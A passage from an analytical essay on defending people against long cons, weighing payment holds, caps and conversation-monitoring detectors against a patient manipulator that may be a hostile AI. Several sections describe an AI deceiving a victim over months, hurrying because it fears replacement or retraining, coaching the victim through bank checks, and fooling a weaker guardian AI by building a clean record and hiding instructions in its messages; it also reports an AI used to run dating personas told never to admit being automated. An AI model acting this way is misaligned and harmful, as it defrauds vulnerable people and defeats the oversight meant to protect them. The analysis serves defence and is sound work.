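People who visit more often may have different tastes, so he also ran regressions that accounted for how many ads people saw and when. Wider spacing made the ads on the second visit more effective, but the result was statistically significant only for visits up to 15 days apart. If people had seen many ads on the first visit, wider spacing made them less likely to look at the restaurant, because the effect of those ads had more time to fade.

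To explain this, Sahni used a model in which the memory of an ad fades as *a*^−*d*, where *a* is the ad's age. The decay rate *d* is higher if the person still remembered the previous ad well when the new one appeared. Two ads in quick succession therefore leave a weaker memory than two ads a week apart. Sahni's data contradicted an older model, in which each ad adds to a stock of goodwill that shrinks at a constant rate. That model implies that advertisers should always bunch their ads just before the purchase.

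Suppose the contact needs 20% fewer hours under a 15-minute daily cap than under a 30-minute one, because the hours are better spaced. The con would then take 40 hours instead of 50, or 160 days instead of 200. At a daily hazard of 0.5%, it would survive 45% of the time instead of 37%. Under the 30-minute cap it survives 61% of the time, so the tighter cap still protects the surveyor better, but by less than the basic model predicts.

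But remembering a restaurant is different from trusting someone, and Hall's research on friendship could point in the opposite direction. He found that people who move from one stage of friendship to the next double or triple the time they spend together within three weeks. Wellman reports in *331 Time & Close Friendship* that about 43 hours together in the first three weeks doubled the chance of a casual friendship. A cap of half an hour a day allows ten and a half hours in that time. If friendship needs a burst of time together, a cap might prevent it, although people may spend more time together because they have already become friends. Nobody has compared the same number of hours with an AI packed into a week and spread over months, so it isn't clear whether spacing would help or hinder a manipulator.

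### Why an AI might hurry

A hostile AI would not face wages, quotas or raids, but it could still have reasons not to wait. Its developer may replace it with a newer model or retrain it in a way that changes its aims. Developers do withdraw models that people are still using. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions in passing a user who moved to Claude Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic deprecated its Claude Sonnet 4 model. A rival system might also reach the same goal first, or people might improve their defenses while the AI waits.

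These reasons all raise *r*, and they can make limits powerful even when nobody is looking for a deception. An AI that expects to be replaced after 30 days on average, at a constant daily risk, has an *r* of about 3.3%. If it needs 50 hours of contact and is allowed two hours a day, the deception takes 25 days and keeps 43% of its value. At half an hour a day, it keeps less than 4%. Such an AI would probably try something quicker or not try at all.

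However, replacement is a reason to hurry only if it would defeat the AI's purpose. An AI that expected its successor to share its aims could leave the surveyor to the next model, much as scam workers hand their victims over to a specialist. It might also expect people to give AI systems more authority in the future, so waiting could increase *V* faster than the risks reduce it. A guardian can't tell how impatient an AI is from its behavior in a short test, and so can't count on a high *r*.

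A long plan is also fragile because it depends on memory and a stable aim. Unless the person's chat history provides that memory, the AI has to keep notes somewhere, and a developer could find or delete them. An AI whose aims varied from one session to the next would not reliably continue the manipulation.

A writer on a forum about AI risk recently reviewed the psychology of influence and concluded that "hyper-persuasion" of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat at present. The reviewer notes that many well-known techniques have small effects. For example, getting someone to agree to a minor request first explains only about 2% to 3% of the variation in whether they agree to a larger one. The reviewer also found little evidence of human master manipulators whose skills an AI could copy.

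Much of that evidence concerns human persuaders, and AI systems have been more persuasive than very good ones in text conversations. Most of it also concerns brief encounters. The reviewer considers long-term dependence on AI more dangerous than one-off persuasion and calls for more research on it. So the review gives good reason to doubt that an AI could talk the surveyor out of his savings in an afternoon, but weaker reason to doubt that it could do so over three months.

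### Dating apps with AI matches

A case from 2026 shows how easily people can now run deceptive conversations on a large scale. Anthropic found that a China-based app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to play many of the people on them. In two weeks of April, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, or nearly two messages a second. That is an average of at most 94 messages per person, or about seven a day.

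The apps told users that everyone on them was human. About three-quarters of the profiles they saw were AI personas, and the rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid to make video calls, follow users on social media and send messages suggested by another AI model. The studio instructed Claude never to admit that it was automated, to deflect requests for video calls and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Separate software tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. The studio therefore supplied much of the memory and planning that a long con requires, and Claude only had to write the next message.

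Anthropic does not report what the network cost to run. The studio evidently still found it worthwhile to pay people for tasks that Claude couldn't do. But the case suggests why a cap would cost an automated attacker so little. The cost of a conversation with an AI depends mainly on the number of messages, so 50 hours of conversation should cost about the same over 100 days as over 25. The software can talk to other people between sessions.

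The studio, though, made money from the conversation itself. Messages and matches used up a quota, and users paid for more with coins they bought in the app. The studio therefore had no reason to wait for a big request at the end, the way someone running a usual long con would. A limit of half an hour a day would have cut its income directly, while for the surveyor's contact it only postponed the payment.

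People also chose the aim and ran the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another case in which people did both. A network in Cambodia posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, and its operators wrote some prompts by hand and left other conversations to an automated chatbot. An AI did not run a long con on its own initiative in either case, so neither shows how long a hostile AI would choose to wait.

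The dating network shows that a discovery may not protect the victims straight away. Anthropic banned the accounts behind it and shared details with Apple and Google, but Digital Trends reports that several of the apps stayed in the stores for months after the discovery. People still chatting on those apps may not have known about it. In the cost model, the hazard *h* counts only discoveries that end the con.

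## Test payment delays on people who already trust the fraudster

The surveyor had been talking to his contact for three months when the bank held his payment, and he was sure of what he wanted. Banks, brokers and police forces now stop real payments by people in a similar position, so their records are the best evidence on whether a delay still helps once trust has formed. These records are case files and totals from the organisations that run the schemes. They leave a serious gap, because none of them compares people who faced a hold with similar people who did not.

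### Who can stop a payment, and for how long

British banks normally have to carry out a payment by the end of the next business day. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) describes an exception that took effect on 30 October 2024. A bank may take longer if, by that deadline, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer and needs more time to question the customer or a third party. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, explains in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that the delay can last up to four business days, and that the bank must tell the customer about it and give its reasons. The bank must also base its suspicion on objective facts. An unusual payment, such as a retired man moving his savings into an investment,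 is only a reason to start asking questions, because many honest customers make unusual payments too.

American brokerage firms can hold transactions much longer. *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, a rule from their regulator, FINRA, covers customers aged 65 or over and younger adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. A firm that reasonably believes someone is exploiting such a customer may hold a withdrawal or a securities trade for 15 business days. It can add 10 business days if its own review supports the suspicion, and another 30 once it has reported the case to a state authority or a court, for a total of 55 business days, or about eleven weeks. The rule does not require firms to impose these holds.

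Within two business days, the firm must also notify the customer's trusted contact, a person the customer has named for this purpose, unless it suspects that person of taking part in the fraud. Someone outside the fraud then hears about the payment before the money leaves, whereas the surveyor's daughter did not. But in a 2024 survey of investors cited in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02*, only 42% said they had named a trusted contact.

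Firms have told FINRA that even 55 days can be too short because the authorities often have not finished investigating by then. On August 13, 2026, FINRA asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve longer holds and a new delay of up to 10 business days for customers of any age. The longest hold for exploited older customers would nearly triple, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026).

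Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, is meant for people who refuse to believe that someone is deceiving them. The police can order banks to restrict a person's accounts if they judge that the person is likely to send money to a scammer, or to withdraw cash or draw on credit for one. Among other factors, they consider whether the person is still in touch with the scammer, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025). The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that an order is a last resort and lasts 30 days, and that the police can renew it up to five times. The longest possible order therefore lasts 180 days, compared with three days for the surveyor's hold.

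By 15 February 2026, the police had issued 12 orders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force. The police had lifted one because they judged that the person was no longer at risk, and two had ended after all five extensions. The ministry does not say what those two people did next, but in about six months the police had evidently not become confident enough to lift their orders early. Like the surveyor's hold, an order does not stop the scammer from writing to the victim.

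Some limits apply even when nobody suspects fraud. At a cryptocurrency machine, a customer feeds in banknotes and the machine sends cryptocurrency to whatever address the customer enters, which may belong to a fraudster. Since 2024, California has barred the companies that run these machines from taking more than $1,000 a day from any one customer. At that rate, losing $60,000 would take 60 days, which gives a relative some time to find out. But the limit applies to each company separately, so a victim can carry on at another company's machine, and a fraudster who has already waited three months can probably wait another two. It is also hard to tell whether such limits reduce losses, because victims who put less money through the machines might be paying by bank transfer instead.

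### One transfer or many

A hold stops a single payment, so it matters how many payments a con involves. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counts the payments that customers were deceived into authorising. The averages below come from dividing the 2025 totals in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

| Type of fraud | Payments per case | Average loss per case | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
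| Romance | 9.7 | £6,200 | £640 |
| Investment | 3.8 | £14,900 | £3,900 |
| Advance fee (a charge to release money or goods that don't exist) | 3.5 | £2,400 | £700 |
| Impersonating the police or the victim's bank | 3.2 | £9,200 | £2,900 |
| Impersonating another organisation | 1.7 | £2,000 | £1,200 |
| Invoice (a genuine bill redirected to the fraudster) | 1.6 | £17,900 | £11,000 |
| Purchase (goods that never arrive) | 1.5 | £670 | £450 |
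| Fake order from the victim's boss | 1.3 | £28,000 | £22,000 |

Romance fraud, the type closest to a long con, involves far more payments per case than any other. Investment fraud comes second, and banks may record some romance-baiting scams there because they end in a fake investment. The figures probably understate how many payments each victim makes, because UK Finance counts each account as a separate case, so someone who pays a fraudster from two banks appears as two cases.

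In principle, this gives banks several chances to step in. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of querying any one fraudulent payment, and the chances are independent. If a con involves a single payment, the bank has a 10% chance of querying it. If the con involves ten or so, the bank has about a 64% chance of querying at least one. It will probably miss the early payments, but those tend to be small.

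However, the chances are unlikely to be independent. The FCA's *Combating romance fraud* (2025), a review of how banks and payment firms handle such fraud, found that fraudsters often begin by requesting small sums, which look like the customer's ordinary spending. Once a bank treats the recipient as trusted, its systems are less likely to flag later payments. The small payments therefore give the fraudster a good record with both the bank and the victim.

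One victim in the review made 403 payments in a year and lost more than £72,000. The bank noticed none of this until afterwards. Even a 1% independent chance of querying each payment would have given it a 98% chance of querying at least one. The payments averaged about £180, so a daily limit low enough to stop them would have interfered with the weekly shopping. A cumulative cap would have stopped them once their total reached it.

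Romance fraud has also moved towards smaller and more frequent payments. In 2020, UK Finance counted 5.7 payments per case, averaging about £1,350. By 2025, the average payment had fallen by more than half. Fraudsters may have learned to stay below the amounts that trigger an alert, which would be some evidence that controls make them more patient. But payments per case also rose for most other types of fraud, and people may be more willing to report small losses now that banks have to refund many victims.

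### What victims tell their bank

The FCA reviewed 60 confirmed cases at six firms, with losses from £100 to £428,249. It included only cases in which the victim lost money, and it acknowledges that firms prevent many others. The review can therefore show how protection fails, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

In 42% of the cases, or about 25, the victim gave the firm a misleading explanation. Some claimed to have met the fraudster in person or to have known them for years, and one produced fabricated documents to justify a payment. The FCA notes that victims often mislead firms under the fraudster's influence. A woman who believes her partner is stuck abroad without money will see a bank's questions as an obstacle, and she may already have agreed with him on what to say.

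A plausible explanation can be enough for bank staff to let a very large sum through. One customer visited a branch to make 15 international payments totalling £190,000, supposedly to buy property in their country of origin. The staff didn't ask for paperwork or ask why the money was going to several accounts in different names. Either question might have revealed that the story was false, so this was partly a failure of training.

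Another victim truthfully told the firm that they wanted to send cryptocurrency to Iraq because their "partner" in the military could accept nothing else, and showed staff screenshots of the conversations. The firm intervened four times without recognising the fraud, and the payments continued.

Scripted questions seem to work especially badly. The FCA found poor outcomes in nearly all the cases it reviewed at one firm that relied heavily on scripted chat messages in its app. Such questions are also easy to prepare for. If the surveyor's contact were a capable AI, it could go through the bank's likely questions with him during the three-day hold and suggest answers that fit his life. Human fraudsters already do some of this. The FCA says they have a good working knowledge of how banks operate and how to get around their controls.

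If a bank refuses a payment, the customer can pay through another firm. Some victims in the review began paying from accounts at other firms, and some fraudsters told victims which firm to open an account with. The victim would then move money there from their main bank, which saw only a transfer to the customer's own account. When the FCA consulted on payment delays in 2024, respondents warned that a customer who trusts the fraudster may use another provider if their bank refuses the payment. They wanted to use the delay to talk the customer out of the payment, and the final guidance confirms that the rules don't prevent this.

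Banks can also ignore warnings from relatives. One victim's father told a local branch about the fraud and his child's vulnerabilities, but the branch did nothing. The fraud went on for nearly 18 months and cost £121,000. Several firms were reluctant to act on what relatives told them because the relatives had no formal authority over the account. The FCA says it may be appropriate to talk to a family member even without that authority if there are signs of fraud. Relatives need to know this when they call, because the first person they speak to may say they can't discuss the account.

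### When someone brings news

In early 2024, the FBI began phoning people to warn them that they were caught in a cryptocurrency investment fraud. By January 2025, this programme, Operation Level Up, had notified more than 4,300 people and saved them an estimated $285 million, Texas Border Business reported. According to Lehigh Valley Press' *FBI takes action to thwart crypto scams* (2025), 76% of them had not known they were being defrauded, so about 3,300 people still believed in the investment when the FBI called.

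One of them had been planning to invest another $1 million. A second was going to sell her home to raise $500,000, and a third had taken $500,000 out of his retirement account. None of the three invested any more after the FBI intervened. They had trusted the fraudsters about as much as anyone can, so people can evidently lose even that much trust quickly. But the FBI had every reason to publicise its best cases, and others go less well. FOX 26 Houston's *Operation Level Up* notes that victims don't always stop dealing with the scammers, even after reporting the scam themselves.

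The calls probably work because victims learn from them that the trading account is a dummy, as an FBI official put it in TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes*. They would not learn this just by waiting. If the surveyor spends his three-day hold watching the account's balance rise, he will be keener to invest at the end than at the start.

In the successful cases in the FCA's review, the delay also helped because an employee acted during it. One employee sent a customer case studies of romance scams and suggested comparing them with their own experience. When the employee phoned again, the customer confirmed their suspicions, and the firm prevented further losses. Other staff suggested reverse image searches, which can show that a supposed partner's photographs belong to someone else, and helped customers with online checks that disproved the fraudster's story. In another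 case, a customer tried to make five payments to a new recipient in one day. The firm held the last two so that someone could review them, and prevented further losses.

Talking a victim out of trusting a fraudster may take much longer than the law allows a payment to be held. One firm called a victim 11 times over six weeks to break the fraudster's influence and restore the victim's confidence. A British payment delay would have expired in the first week, though an American hold on an older customer's account could have lasted all six.

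It also helps if the customer can check the news independently. Fraudsters often pose as the police or a bank, and UK Finance recorded more than 6,000 such cases in 2025, so customers have good reason to distrust a stranger who claims to be from the FBI. A patient fraudster could also prepare the victim for such a call, just as he could for a bank's warning. A reverse image search is more convincing because the victim sees the result for himself, but it finds something only if the fraudster stole the photographs. If an AI generated the face, the search will find no original, which may reassure the victim.

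Under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, British bank branches can call the police to speak to a customer in person. In April 2025, staff made such a call about two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and had returned to the bank because the roofers wanted another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed the customers and were waiting outside in a van. This was fast pressure, and the arrests ended it. Firms told the FCA that the Protocol does not always work when the customer remains under the fraudster's influence. It also depends on people going to a branch. Only about 1% of the fraudulent payments that customers authorised in 2025, and about 6% of the money, went through branches.

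The fourth premise of the case against limits was that they no longer change what people do once they trust the manipulator. That looks roughly right for a delay during which nobody contacts the customer, but it is too pessimistic about a delay in which somebody brings credible news. Such news still fails to persuade some people, though it is unclear how many. Singapore issued only 12 orders restricting accounts in seven and a half months, compared with 16,821 scam cases in the first half of 2026. The low number of orders does not necessarily mean that almost everyone can be persuaded, because the police can only restrict the accounts of people they find in time, and many victims don't speak to an officer until the money has gone.

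### Totals without a comparison

The savings these schemes report are less certain than the numbers of people they contact. The FBI's figure of $285 million, about $66,000 for each person notified, depends on how much more those people would otherwise have paid, which nobody can observe. The Banking Protocol led to 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests in 2025, and UK Finance says it prevented losses of £58.8 million. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that interventions with victims prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses in six months. If branch staff stop a payment but the customer sends the money from his phone that evening, the same sum could be counted as both saved and lost.

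Comparing national losses before and after a new rule doesn't help much either. In 2025, the first full year in which British banks could use the longer delay, losses rose by 23% for romance fraud and by 40% for investment fraud, but they might have risen even more without the delay. UK Finance also points out that many of the investment frauds probably began in earlier years, because victims take so long to discover them. A rule requiring banks to refund many victims took effect three weeks before the delay did. It gave banks a stronger reason to stop fraud and victims a stronger reason to report it, so the national figures can't isolate the delay's effect.

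In Singapore, by contrast, losses to scams fell by 17.9%, or about S$90 million, in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. A dozen restriction orders can hardly explain a fall that large, and the police attribute it to many measures, including orders to technology companies and limits on SIM cards. The evidence on the American rule is mainly FINRA's opinion of its own rules. A review it launched in 2019 found that its protections for older investors had been helpful and effective.

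Banks could learn far more from a fairly simple trial. When they consider a payment suspicious, they could randomly assign the customer to a four-day delay, an immediate call from a trained employee, or both. Every customer would get some protection, so the trial would be easier to defend than one that gave some customers none. After six months, the banks would compare how much each group had lost, including through other banks and at cryptocurrency machines. This would show whether the delay or the call prevents more of the losses. It would also show how many people merely pay later, which banks can't learn by counting cancelled payments.

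### Honest payments that get caught

None of these totals includes the honest payments that the schemes delay, and there are bound to be many. Faster Payments, the system that carries most British bank transfers, handles more than five billion payments a year. UK Finance counted 486,050 fraudulent payments that customers authorised in 2025, or fewer than one in 10,000. If a bank's software flagged 80% of the fraudulent payments and only 0.1% of the honest ones, it would still delay more than 12 honest payments for every fraudulent one. If it flagged 1% of the honest payments, it would delay about 125.

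A delay of a day or two is a nuisance for most of those customers, but it could be much worse for someone paying a deposit on a house. Under the British rule, the bank has to compensate customers for interest and charges caused directly by the delay, such as a late-payment fee, but not for wider losses such as a missed investment. Sellers can lose out too. Respondents to the FCA's consultation described a shop that sees no money arrive, assumes the customer has cancelled and keeps the goods. The payment then arrives days later.

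The FCA says that firms struggle to distinguish romance fraud from complicated relationship breakdowns, and it found cases in which the victim and the fraudster had met in person. A man who sends money to his real wife overseas may tell his bank that they have been together for years, but some victims say the same, so the bank can't rely on his word. If victims lie more often to protect fraudsters, banks will have to ask honest customers for more proof.

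Longer restrictions are harder on each person. FINRA's January 2026 proposal would have allowed a hold of up to 145 business days, or about seven months. The American Securities Association, an industry group, supports short delays but warned that long holds could lock older people out of their accounts, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026). In Singapore, 10 of the 12 people under restriction orders had to ask the police for money for daily expenses. The police approved all of these requests. The government has decided not to prioritise gentler restrictions, such as spending limits, because banks would have to make major changes to their systems.

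If information is what changes people's minds, a bank can reduce these harms by calling early. The man with the overseas wife could show his marriage certificate the same afternoon and have his payment released. A silent hold would delay his payment for the full four days and give the surveyor no new information.

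## Watch the whole relationship, not single messages

Even a prompt call from the bank comes at the end of a long con, when the surveyor is already trying to send his savings. The conversation may have shown signs of trouble weeks earlier. A filter that checks one message at a time would probably miss them, because each message in the trust-building phase is harmless on its own, and one like "Did you sleep well?" could just as easily come from a friend.

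### What the filters flagged

Gressel and colleagues tested three companies' filters on conversations of this kind. They could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each ran for seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and stopped before the scammer began extracting money. Three experts on these scams read 40% of the dialogues to check that they were realistic. The researchers ran each message through each filter separately, and counted a dialogue as flagged if any message set off the filter. They did the same with two faster kinds of scam and with ordinary chats.

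| Dialogues (250 of each kind) | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the three tools made a true detection, so the 18.8% is not a partial success. When the researchers inspected the flagged romance-baiting dialogues, they found that every flag was a mistake. In one case, the filter had classed a friendly joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment.

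OpenAI and Google designed their tools mainly to catch abusive language, and the tools missed every kind of scam, so we learn little about long cons from their failure on romance-baiting. Llama Guard's result on romance-baiting is more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency. Still, a machine wrote all the dialogues, the romance-baiting ones never reached a request for money, and newer filters may do better.

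Even a request for money can be hard to interpret on its own. In *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that sorts messages into the stages of a romance scam and tested it on 152 short passages from Reddit, one at a time. It identified the first request for money in only 8 of 28 cases and mistook the other 20 for the later stage, in which the scammer keeps asking. It still recognised these as scams, so a user would have been warned. But a passage about a woman who broke her phone and wanted a new one doesn't show whether she had asked for anything before. This matters to a guardian because a victim who has just had the first request probably still has most of their money.

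### Detectors with a memory

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) presents a detector that keeps a running summary of the conversation. After the first three messages, a language model summarises what has happened, compares who the sender claims to be with who they appear to be, and sets a threat level. It updates the summary every five messages if it finds no threat and every two if the threat is high. The detector also uses the summary and the latest messages to decide whether the conversation is heading towards a scam.

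A detector that kept a running summary of each conversation found all 83 scams in a test on 83 real conversations with romance fraudsters, half of which ran longer than about 470 turns. Other versions found 7.1% when they checked each message alone, 48.2% when they had only the last six messages, and 97.6% when they read the whole transcript at once. The detector with the summary also processed less than a twentieth as much text as it would have if it had reread the whole conversation at each check, which matters if a guardian has millions of people to protect.

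The detector typically raised its first alarm at the sixth turn. If it worked this well in ordinary use, it would raise the detection hazard from the first day, and waiting three months would be too risky for most attackers. But little trust has built up by the sixth turn, so the detector can hardly have been recognising slow manipulation. It may have been recognising stock characters, since these fraudsters posed as military officers, oil workers, doctors and celebrities. A more original attacker would then be harder to detect. All 83 conversations were scams, so a detector that flagged everyone would also have scored 100%.

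The researchers therefore tested it on innocent conversations too. It wrongly flagged 2.7% of 150 ordinary ones and 6.6% of 76 that they had written to resemble the start of a scam. The errors in the second group included a relative's genuine request for money, a harmless discussion of cryptocurrency, and two of the ten chats that began with a wrong number.

None of the 150 ordinary conversations had more than 32 turns, whereas a friendship can run to thousands. A detector that keeps checking has more chances to raise a false alarm. If it checks every five turns, it makes about 94 checks over 469 turns. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag 9% of honest friendships of that length. At 1% per check, it would flag 61%.

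The detector also missed two scams in a separate collection of 128. Both were real conversations that ended before the scammer asked for money or proposed an investment. They resemble the surveyor's first three months more closely than the scams it caught.

Recognising a scam is also easier than predicting when it will become expensive. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used language models to reconstruct 11,573 conversations from reports people filed with the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. After each turn, a model estimated whether the scammer was about to enter the final stage, for instance by asking for payment. Each model's score was how often it rated a turn near that stage as riskier than an earlier one, so guessing would score 50%.

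Four general-purpose language models scored between 63% and 70%. A rule that only counted the turns so far scored 77.6%, and the best model trained for the task scored 83.4%. When the researchers set the alarm to go off wrongly 10% of the time, warnings came only about one to two turns before the final stage. The reconstructed conversations were mostly short, so the warnings could not have come much earlier, and a single turn in a victim's account might cover a week. The general-purpose models were also older or cheaper than the best systems of 2026. Even so, a guardian can't yet rely on software to detect when the surveyor's contact is about to bring up the investment.

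*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) reports better timing in customer-service conversations, where a trained system usually identified the type of scam within one or two turns of the first evidence, but the surveyor's contact gave no such evidence for three months.

### Signs that build up over months

A guardian who follows the whole relationship could look for growing secrecy, a move to a private channel, withdrawal from other people, a first mention of money or access, and requests that get larger, though all of these also happen in honest relationships.

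The move to a private channel often comes first. In *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025), a language model posed as a potential victim and chatted with real scammers. In one 28-day conversation, the scammer suggested moving to WhatsApp or Telegram on the fifth day, in the twelfth message. Scam syndicates do this partly to escape the original platform's safety systems, according to Gressel and colleagues. But people who meet on a dating app and like each other also exchange numbers within days, so the move by itself is weak evidence of manipulation. It matters more because the original platform can no longer follow the relationship.

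The same scammer then sent a link to a Bitcoin magazine, offered to teach the "victim" about investing and, on day 12, pushed him to install a trading app. Friends also discuss money, and honest financial advisers have to, so the topic alone doesn't identify a scammer. Spokoyny and colleagues report that scammers commonly lead victims to ask whether they may invest, so a guardian who watches only for a request from the scammer may miss the crucial moment.

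Larger requests are especially ambiguous when the other party is an AI assistant. Someone who finds an assistant useful may let it read their calendar, then their email, and eventually pay their bills. People normally come to rely on a good assistant this way, and a hostile one would gain access through the same steps.

Secrecy and isolation are probably better evidence. *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (Amirkhani, Krüger and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 people in Iran who had been deceived through online dating. A single incident seldom made them suspicious. They explained away the first oddities and began to doubt the relationship as more accumulated. One woman asked for a photo and heard nothing for 19 days. Another became suspicious when her boyfriend told her to unfollow all his friends on Instagram, which cut her off from people who might have contradicted his story.

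An honest friend usually has little reason to prevent such contact, so a guardian should take any attempt to prevent it seriously. But genuine couples in Iran often keep their relationships secret too, because the law there prohibits romantic relationships before marriage. A gay teenager with hostile parents may do the same anywhere.

Withdrawal from other people is harder to interpret. New couples often see less of their friends, and someone who asks a chatbot for more advice may be happy with the people in their life. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) treats a rise in advice-seeking and a fall in satisfaction with human relationships as separate measures, and cautions against using automated labels as diagnoses. Affection doesn't prove fraud either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations with chatbots,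 not fraudsters, tended to continue more than twice as long after a message in which the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages.

Gressel and colleagues suggest looking for a sequence, such as intimacy that grows quickly, followed by talk of money. This should work better than looking for any one sign. To measure how much better, researchers would need a large collection of long, innocent relationships, including some in which people fell in love quickly and then bought a house together.

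### Most alerts would be wrong

Most alarms from a detector that watches relationships are false, as they are for a bank that checks payments, because honest cases vastly outnumber frauds. Suppose a service has a million users, 1,000 of whom are in a long con. Its detector catches 90% of the cons and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It then raises 900 true alerts and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are right. With the error rates Adnan and colleagues measured on their mixed collection (98.4% of scams caught, 2.7% of innocent conversations flagged), only about 3.5% would be right.

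A second signal improves this greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first signal's. The table's figures apply when every signal has the same 90% and 5% rates and the service raises an alert only when all the signals agree.

| Signals required | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Two | 810 | about 2,500 | 24% |
| Three | 729 | about 125 | 85% |

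The signals in a conversation are rarely independent. Someone in a new romance can become more secretive, move to a private channel and see less of their friends, all in the same month. If half the people wrongly flagged by the first signal also show the second, the service still raises almost 25,000 false alerts, and only about 3% of its alerts are correct.

The second signal should therefore come from a different source. A bank may suspect an account because other customers have reported it, which doesn't depend on how attached the surveyor is to his contact. But each extra requirement means more cons are missed, and waiting for a suspicious payment loses much of the advantage of watching the conversation.

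A low share of correct alerts may be acceptable if the response is mild. If staff spent 20 minutes on the phone for each of the 50,850 alerts, they would spend about 19 hours for each long-con victim they reached. Investment fraud cost British victims an average of £14,900 per case in 2025, so the calls could be worthwhile even if many of them failed. Freezing an account on the same evidence would be indefensible. Even the calls would do some harm, because almost 50,000 people would hear that an honest friend might be a criminal, and some would ignore the next warning.

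Relatives who read the messages themselves may not do better. Adnan and colleagues showed 12 conversations to 100 people, who identified 73.5% of the scams but recognised only 49.5% of the innocent conversations as safe. The researchers counted "not sure" as wrong, so some of these errors were hesitation rather than false accusations.

In a separate study of 45 people who used the detector, participants chose a safe action after 87% of its scam warnings, and after 67% of the warnings they disagreed with. These figures are encouraging, but the participants had no emotional stake in the conversations they judged. Some of the people Amirkhani and colleagues interviewed had recognised the deception in their own relationship and stayed anyway.

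### Watching words or watching actions

A guardian that reads everything will learn about illnesses, debts and sexual relationships, and will read messages from people who never agreed to this. Adnan and colleagues reduce the problem by using models that an operator can run on its own computers, so conversations don't have to go to an outside AI company. Software on the surveyor's phone could go further by keeping the messages there and sending only an alert.

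An alert can be dangerous if it goes to the wrong person. Amirkhani and colleagues note that people in some cultures may think the shame of a romance scam justifies a father killing the victim. Automatically alerting the family could do more harm there than the fraud. The user should be able to choose who receives the alert, although a victim under a fraudster's influence might choose badly.

A guardian that reads the messages can also be weaker than the manipulator that writes them. Suppose the surveyor's contact is a highly capable AI, and the guardian is a less capable one that keeps a running summary. In the second week, the contact warns him about romance scams. In the fifth, it encourages him to phone his daughter more often. By the third month, the summary describes an unusually considerate friend, which makes the investment proposal seem less suspicious to the guardian. The memory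 that helps the guardian catch ordinary fraudsters has also let the contact build a good record. The contact could even hide instructions to the guardian in its messages.

The high detection rates don't show how well a guardian would resist this. The 83 conversations came from human fraudsters, who presumably didn't know that a detector would later read them. Language models wrote 18 of the scams in the mixed collection, and the detector caught all 18, but the researchers do not report letting those models practise against it.

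A guardian that watches only actions doesn't need to read the contact's arguments. It might notice that the surveyor has added a new payee, installed an unfamiliar trading app or shared a password. However persuasive the contact is, the guardian still sees a £60,000 payment to an account the surveyor has never paid before. It also needs less private information, some of which the bank already has.

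But this guardian gets much less information, and gets it later. For three months, the surveyor only exchanged messages for half an hour a day, so his first suspicious action might be the transfer itself. The attacker can also evade the guardian the way fraudsters evade banks, by starting with small payments and giving the surveyor a cover story to repeat.

If an alert requires both guardians to be suspicious, there will be fewer false alarms, but an attacker who wins over the guardian that reads the messages can prevent any alert. An early phone call could still require both, because a mistake in either direction does less harm at that stage. A large payment or a change in who controls an account should trigger a check on its own. The guardian that reads the messages could ask for extra checks, but it should have no power to waive that one.

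## Add protections that do not depend on speed

A rule that requires a check on every large payment works the same way on the hundredth day of a relationship as on the first. Exposure limits and cooling-off delays only slow a con, so a patient attacker can wait them out. Other structural protections limit how much the person can lose, how far an adviser can exclude other people from a decision, or how long one adviser stays in place. An attacker may find ways around these too, but cannot do so just by waiting.

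### A cap on the total

Suppose a fraudster has won someone's complete trust, and the only obstacle is a limit of $1,000 a day, like the one California sets for cryptocurrency machines. In 100 days, the fraudster can take $100,000. A cumulative cap of $10,000 that applies until the customer gets an independent check would stop the payments after the tenth day, no matter how long the fraudster waits.

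The cumulative cap makes the most difference when nobody is likely to notice the fraud. If the chance of detection is 0.5% each day the fraud continues, and discovery ends the payments, the fraudster can expect to take about $78,000 under the daily limit and $9,700 under the cumulative cap. If the chance is 5%, the fraudster can expect to take about $19,000 under the daily limit and a little under $8,000 under the cap. Unlike a daily limit, which gives people time to discover the fraud, a cumulative cap protects most of the money even if nobody ever does.

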